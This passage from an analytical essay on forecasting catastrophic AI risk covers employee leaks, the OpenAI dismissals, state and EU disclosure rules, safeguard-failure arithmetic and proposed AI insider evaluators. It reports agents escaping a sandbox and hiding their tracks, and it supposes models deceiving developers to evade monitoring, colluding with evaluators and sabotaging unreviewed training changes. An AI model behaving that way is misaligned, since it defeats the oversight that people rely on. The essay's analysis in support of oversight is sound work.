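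Money could bias employees toward either praise or warnings. Staff at such companies usually hold shares, and Anthropic had gone public by the time the article appeared, so a warning that might lower the share price is more credible than praise. But calling a model "too powerful to release" is also good advertising. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Because of these incentives, a forecaster should also discount the companies' official statements.

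The Axios article justifies a moderate update. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 30% chance that controls on these internal models were seriously inadequate. If such an article would appear 80% of the time when they are inadequate and 50% of the time when they aren't, the estimate rises to 41%. A named employee describing a specific test result would justify a larger update.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

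How much employees tell outsiders depends partly on what happens to those who talk. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

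The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group, among others, and wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

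OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not specify what they had shared, perhaps because it couldn't do so without repeating the sensitive information, or because its case was weak.

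Whichever side is right, the episode gives OpenAI's remaining staff reason to be more careful about what they tell outsiders, especially where the rules are unclear. If OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who share too much with outsiders lose their jobs, and if the researchers' account is accurate, this can happen even to people whose job is to talk to outside evaluators. Their caution could reduce what METR learns in its official work as well as what journalists learn from leaks.

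Silence from OpenAI's staff is therefore less reassuring than it was. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious hidden problem at 20%, and used to think there was a 40% chance that staff would reveal such a problem within six months. Six months of silence would then have lowered the estimate to 13%. If the dismissals have halved the chance that staff would reveal a problem, the same silence lowers the estimate only to 17%.

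The dismissals did not completely stop people from talking. Axios found its two dozen sources less than two months later, although Mills doesn't specify how many worked at OpenAI. But those sources spoke anonymously and in general terms. Detailed test results would help a forecaster far more, but a nervous employee is most likely to hold those back because a company can trace them more easily.

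## What developers disclose, and which disclosures would change a forecast

If employees are becoming more careful about what they tell outsiders, forecasters depend more on what the law requires developers to disclose. The main rules come from California, New York and the European Union. Developers already produce long documents under these rules, but most of the information that would help estimate the probability of a failure goes to regulators, who keep it confidential.

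### What the rules require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also covers a law in Illinois. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the act since August 2026, for example by demanding access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

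The table uses the text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Europe, it relies mainly on summaries by the law firm BCLP, the Future of Life Institute (2025) and Charnock and colleagues. The brackets show who sees each item.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
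| Safety framework | Publish it and review it every year (public) | The same, but "in detail" (public) | Send it to the EU's AI Office (regulator; OpenAI also publishes a summary) |
| Report on a new model | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the release date (public) | The same (public) | Send a full report before the model goes on the market (regulator) |
| Internal use | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses (regulator) | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule (regulator) | Describe in the model report how the company uses the model, including to develop and check other models (regulator) |
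| Incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery (regulator) | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened (regulator) | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then every four weeks until resolved (regulator) |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff who go to certain officials or colleagues (regulator or company) | None in this act | Protection mainly under the EU's general whistleblower law (regulator) |

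Neither state law requires developers to allow an outside audit. A large developer only has to describe how it uses third parties and what part they played in assessing each new model. The European code goes further by calling for independent evaluators to test models in many cases. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement, along with whistleblower protections.

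Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The European code sets no equivalent thresholds and sorts incidents by type.

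The duty to report incidents is narrower than the definition of risk. In both states, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if someone dies or gets hurt. Developers have to report one kind of incident even if it causes no injury or damage, namely a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. They don't have to report this if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. The European code is broader, because it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if no one is hurt.

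In both states, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of text they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows. This should help forecasters tell redactions that protect trade secrets from those that protect safety or security. Developers must keep the full text for five years, but they never have to publish it.

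The whistleblower rules in California's AI law cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The rules protect reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with an outside organisation could probably not rely on these rules, even if their account is right. Older California whistleblower law still applies.

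### What has come out so far

The public can read the companies' frameworks and their system cards, which SB 53 accepts in place of a separate report on each model. It can learn almost nothing about the confidential filings, which go to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has a link for submitting reports but no count of those received. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

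Forecasters shouldn't be reassured if California's first report counts no incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during a test and caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. KQED is probably right, although the exemption for tests is narrower than it suggests. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't cover agents hiding their tracks from OpenAI, which the test was not meant to elicit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that he considers the gap a mistake.

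None of the other 2026 break-ins is known to have hurt anyone either, so the state could count zero incidents for a year in which the public learned of nine near misses.

The penalties are trivial next to the largest developers' revenue. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $3 million for repeat violations. Fortune (2026) reported in February a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. But both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so a specific published claim deserves somewhat more weight than it would without these laws.

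According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the idea behind SB 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The verification part is far less developed, since the act gives the emergency office no power to inspect a developer. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that would change this, though they are still only proposals. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include independent testing at every stage of a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

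### Ranking disclosures by their effect

Suppose a developer faces four dangerous events a year and has three safeguards. An outside forecaster knows nothing about the safeguards, so each has an unknown failure probability that averages 0.5, and the three are independent. If all three fail, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. The annual risk is then

**4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%**

This table ranks some possible disclosures by how many times they multiply or divide that risk. All the numbers are invented.

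| What the forecaster learns | Annual risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails 1% of the time | 0.01% | 50 times lower |
| There are 40 dangerous events a year instead of four | 5% | 10 times higher |
| One safeguard stopped all eight attempts in a realistic test | 0.1% | 5 times lower |
| One safeguard is switched off | 1% | Twice as high |
| All three safeguards share a single unknown failure probability | 1% | Twice as high |
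| One safeguard is definitely on, after a 20% chance that it was off | 0.375% | A quarter lower |
| The developer has a written policy for all three | 0.5% | None |

Good news changes the risk by the largest factor here because the forecaster started out so pessimistic. Raising the failure probability from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the risk. In percentage points, the strong test result and the switched-off safeguard have almost equal effects, since the first lowers the risk by 0.49 points and the second raises it by 0.5.

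A more trusting forecaster, who assumed that each safeguard fails 1% of the time, would rank the disclosures differently. They would start with a risk of 1 in 25 million a year. A test confirming the 1% would not change that estimate, but learning that one safeguard was off would make it a hundred times higher. An optimist should therefore first ask developers whether the safeguards are on, whereas a pessimist should start with test results.

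The example leaves out a good deal. A test result applies only to the routes that the safeguard covers. If one of the four yearly events bypasses the tested safeguard, the risk after the good result is about 0.26% instead of 0.01%, so the forecast falls by about half instead of fiftyfold. Common-cause failure also limits how far a good result can lower the forecast. If something defeats all three safeguards at once in 0.5% of events, that adds 0.02% a year, twice the risk that the formula gives after the good result.

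Attackers may respond to what a developer publishes, perhaps by switching to a developer with worse results. The example also covers only one company, and no disclosure in the table changes the 1% chance that a catastrophe follows.

### What to ask about internal models

SB 53 and the European code both require reports on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what those reports should disclose about it. They propose 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The questions cover any model used inside the company for sensitive work such as AI research, even if the public can also use it.

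They shortlisted four of the 15. The table lists those four and the four others most directly relevant to the risk formula.

| Question about internal models | On the shortlist? | What a forecaster could learn | Cost they concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards are in place? | Yes | Whether a safeguard exists | May expose weaknesses |
| How has the developer stress-tested them? | No | How often they fail when on | May expose weaknesses or embarrass the company |
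| Which behaviours does it monitor, and how would it respond? | Yes | Whether monitoring covers a given event | May reveal poor internal processes |
| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Yes | The lowest possible failure probability for human review | May reveal gaps in oversight |
| How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? | No | How often dangerous events start, and how often monitoring misses them | May point to weak safeguards |
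| How do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Yes | Whether older test results still apply | May reveal research strategy |
| How long do they work without human steering? | No | How much could go wrong before anyone steps in | May attract public or regulatory scrutiny |
| Who has access? | No | How many insiders could misuse them | May reveal sensitive internal details |

The other seven questions, on topics such as benchmark scores, computing power and staff policies, reveal more about the pace of AI progress or developers' written rules than about how often safeguards fail.

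The shortlist leaves out stress tests, which could have the largest effect in the ranking above. Charnock and colleagues chose its four items because they offered significant benefit with little burden on companies, so they favoured information that is easy to give. Their question about stress tests is about how the developer ran them, but a forecaster most needs the result. It would be better to ask in what share of realistic attempts something got past every safeguard.

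Disclosing what share of training changes experts review would help forecasters, even without data on how often reviewers catch sabotage. Suppose experts review 60% of changes to the training process and would notice 80% of the sabotaged ones they review. Review would then miss 52% of sabotaged changes, 40% because nobody looks at them and another 12% because the reviewer doesn't notice the problem. A forecaster who knew only the 60% figure could rule out any failure probability below 40%, unless the developer concentrates its reviews on the riskiest changes. The true probability would be much higher if a model could tell which changes escape review and sabotage those.

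A list of safeguards is more informative if it gives the share of internal activity that each one covers. Otherwise, a developer can truthfully list a monitoring system that runs on only a tenth of its agents, and readers can't tell how limited it is. Disclosing the shares would not reveal how any of the safeguards works.

Publishing which behaviours a company monitors would also show attackers, and later models, which ones it doesn't. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving this information privately to regulators. They argue that the extra burden would be small because companies that sign the European code must already report serious incidents throughout a model's life. That argument is weak because a report on one incident reveals much less than a list of everything the company watches for. Private disclosure is still the right answer, though it doesn't help outside forecasters.

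Charnock and colleagues discuss the value of disclosing recent incidents, but the only questions about incidents in their list of 15 concern reporting channels and reviews, not how many incidents have happened. They considered asking how many internal deployments are running and for how long, but gave this lower priority. A forecaster would need figures like these to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

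They concede that disclosure has several wider costs. News that a developer has shifted much of its computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up. Developers might also defend poor practices by pointing to a competitor's worse ones. The most serious cost for forecasting, which economists have also noted, is that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining their own practices.

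One proposal is for developers to publish a short report every 90 days, or whenever internal use of their models changes significantly, and to give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Its proponents admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a false claim leaves a written record. This is rather optimistic, because a written record deters a company only if somebody is likely to compare it with the company's logs.

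### AI forecasters inside developers

In June 2026, Abaluck proposed "automated insider forecasts", in which a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading developer's logs, code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would work in a sealed environment and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.

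A high enough probability of catastrophe would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in developing more advanced models, followed by a human audit. Developers could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. This is a better test than the current risk, because a pause might lower the current risk without making it safer to resume.

Every forecast has to specify five things: a condition, an outcome with a severity threshold, a deadline, a place and the model's causal role. Put together as one question, Abaluck's example looks roughly like this:

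> If OpenAI releases GPT-7 to general API customers before 1 June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards, will an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people worldwide by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause?

The question's condition mentions safeguards, unlike most survey questions about AI catastrophes. But it defines them by example, including tiered access and customer checks for risky biology questions. If OpenAI adopted only one of these two, forecasters could disagree about whether the condition had been met. The question should list the exact safeguards and state how many must be missing.

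#### Accuracy on rare events

In the data Abaluck analysed, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters, though they were improving. The proposal therefore requires evaluators to demonstrate their accuracy against human forecasters before anyone relies on them. They would forecast events that happen often enough to score, such as release dates, test results and minor security incidents.

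Passing that test would show little about how well an evaluator forecasts catastrophes. If the true risk is 1 in 5,000 and an evaluator puts it at 1 in 50, the error worsens its Brier score by about 0.0004 on average. In Abaluck's data, GPT-4.1 beat the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.015, nearly forty times as much. The most accurate evaluator on ordinary questions could therefore still overstate the risk of a catastrophe a hundredfold.

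Inside access would help far more with a question like "Was monitoring running on all internal agents last week?" than with forecasting disasters. An evaluator that can read the logs should answer such questions very accurately, and inspectors could check its answers within days. Publishing its probabilities would let forecasters weight their estimates of the risk with and without monitoring. Answering these questions would therefore be a better first use of the system than forecasting disasters.

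#### Collusion

A capable model might persuade or bribe an evaluator to understate the danger. Abaluck would use models from several sources, hide their identities from developers and raise an alarm at any communication between the two sides.

How the regulator combines the evaluators' answers also matters. Suppose there are five evaluators, each with a 10% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, all independently. If a single high forecast triggers a pause, all five must be compromised to prevent a pause, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, but the false alarm rate is 41%. If three of the five must agree, each kind of failure happens about 0.9% of the time. In practice, models make many of the same mistakes, so five evaluators would protect much less than this calculation suggests.

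#### Concealment

Developers might keep information from the evaluators to avoid a pause. Abaluck suggests regular audits to check that the records are complete, with penalties up to criminal liability. These would deter staff from deleting files but would do much less to stop them from hiding a worrying result by discussing it only in person. Abaluck concedes that nobody could entirely prevent models from hiding code and that evaluators would have to allow for this in their forecasts.

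Evaluators could find problems that nobody is hiding. An evaluator that routinely compared Anthropic's list of platforms with its list of active classifiers might have spotted the missing classifiers on the contractor platforms within a day.

The evaluators would also create some risk. A system that can read every leading developer's code would be a very attractive target for spies. Even the published probabilities could leak secrets, because rivals would take a sudden jump as a sign that a developer had made a breakthrough.

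#### Choosing the threshold

Abaluck's only example of a threshold is a 10% risk of extinction within a year, which would call for immediate action. Abaluck leaves lower thresholds to later analysis but accepts that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown.

A threshold of 10% would be far too high for most purposes. An evaluator whose estimates were ten times too low would not report 10% until extinction was certain. If a pause costs $100 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage (both invented figures), it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. With a threshold that low, evaluators must reliably tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and no realistic number of test questions could show that they can.

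The headline figure also depends on the rule for combining different risks. Abaluck suggests that it might be the largest single risk. Under that rule, ten independent risks of 1% each would give a headline figure of 1%, though the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%.

A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by acting on forecasts of more common events. It might order an inspection whenever the evaluators see more than a 20% chance that a model will break out of a test environment within three months. People can check such forecasts often enough to find out whether the evaluators are accurate.

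### Which remedy suits which secret

Simpler remedies are available now, and each suits a different kind of hidden fact.

| Hidden fact | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard is on, and for which uses | Independent audit |
| How a safeguard works | Independent audit, with the details kept private |
| Problems that the developer has not looked for | Independent audit with a right to search |
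| How often a safeguard fails | Published test results without the methods |
| Past incidents and weaknesses that the developer has fixed | Delayed release |
| How many incidents will become public next year | Prediction market |
| The chance of a catastrophe once every safeguard has failed | None of these |

Auditors can see things that would be dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have also found weaknesses in non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Keeping an audit confidential can make a company more open with the auditor, but the public sees only the auditor's conclusions without the evidence,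 as with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

One new California law creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, with the approval criteria due by May 2027, and another sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, so for now the developers with the least to hide will probably be the ones that volunteer.

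A published test result is more useful for estimating failure rates than an auditor's general verdict, because forecasters can put it directly into the formula. It should include the number of attempts, how many got through, the date, the uses covered and who chose the attempts. For example, a developer might report that outside testers planted 200 acts of sabotage among its coding agents' work in October, and that 12 got past every check. The uniform-prior rule then gives a failure probability of 13/202, or 6.4%. A claim to have caught "over 90%" in an unspecified test would be much less useful. If the developer chose the attempts, a forecaster should raise the estimate.

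Delayed release means giving information to regulators immediately and to the public later, when it can do less harm. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for details of how internal models relate to public ones. Since SB 53 already makes developers keep redacted text for five years, a legislature could require them to publish it after two years, unless the original reason for secrecy still applied. By then the text would describe old models and be a poor guide to current risk, but it would show forecasters what past redactions had hidden, which they need to know to judge how worried to be about new ones.

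Prediction markets work badly for rare catastrophes, even apart from the problem that nobody could collect on a bet about extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within a year, and the true chance is 0.5%. A price of 2 cents is four times too high, but a trader who sells at that price must tie up 98 cents for a year to make an average profit of 1.5 cents. At 4% interest, a bank would pay almost 4 cents on the same money. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, the price will probably stay too high.

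Markets suit more common events, such as whether another developer will report a break-in by July. Traders would bet on reported incidents, so a low price could mean either that incidents are rare or that companies are good at keeping them quiet. The operators of a public market also have to watch for insiders who could profit by causing an incident or delaying news of one. Abaluck suggests that developers run internal markets too, giving employees money that they must use to trade. If the trades were anonymous, prices would reflect the views of many more employees than the few worried enough to call a journalist.

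Forecasters would need research, such as more laboratory trials with novices, to better estimate the chance of a catastrophe after every safeguard has failed.
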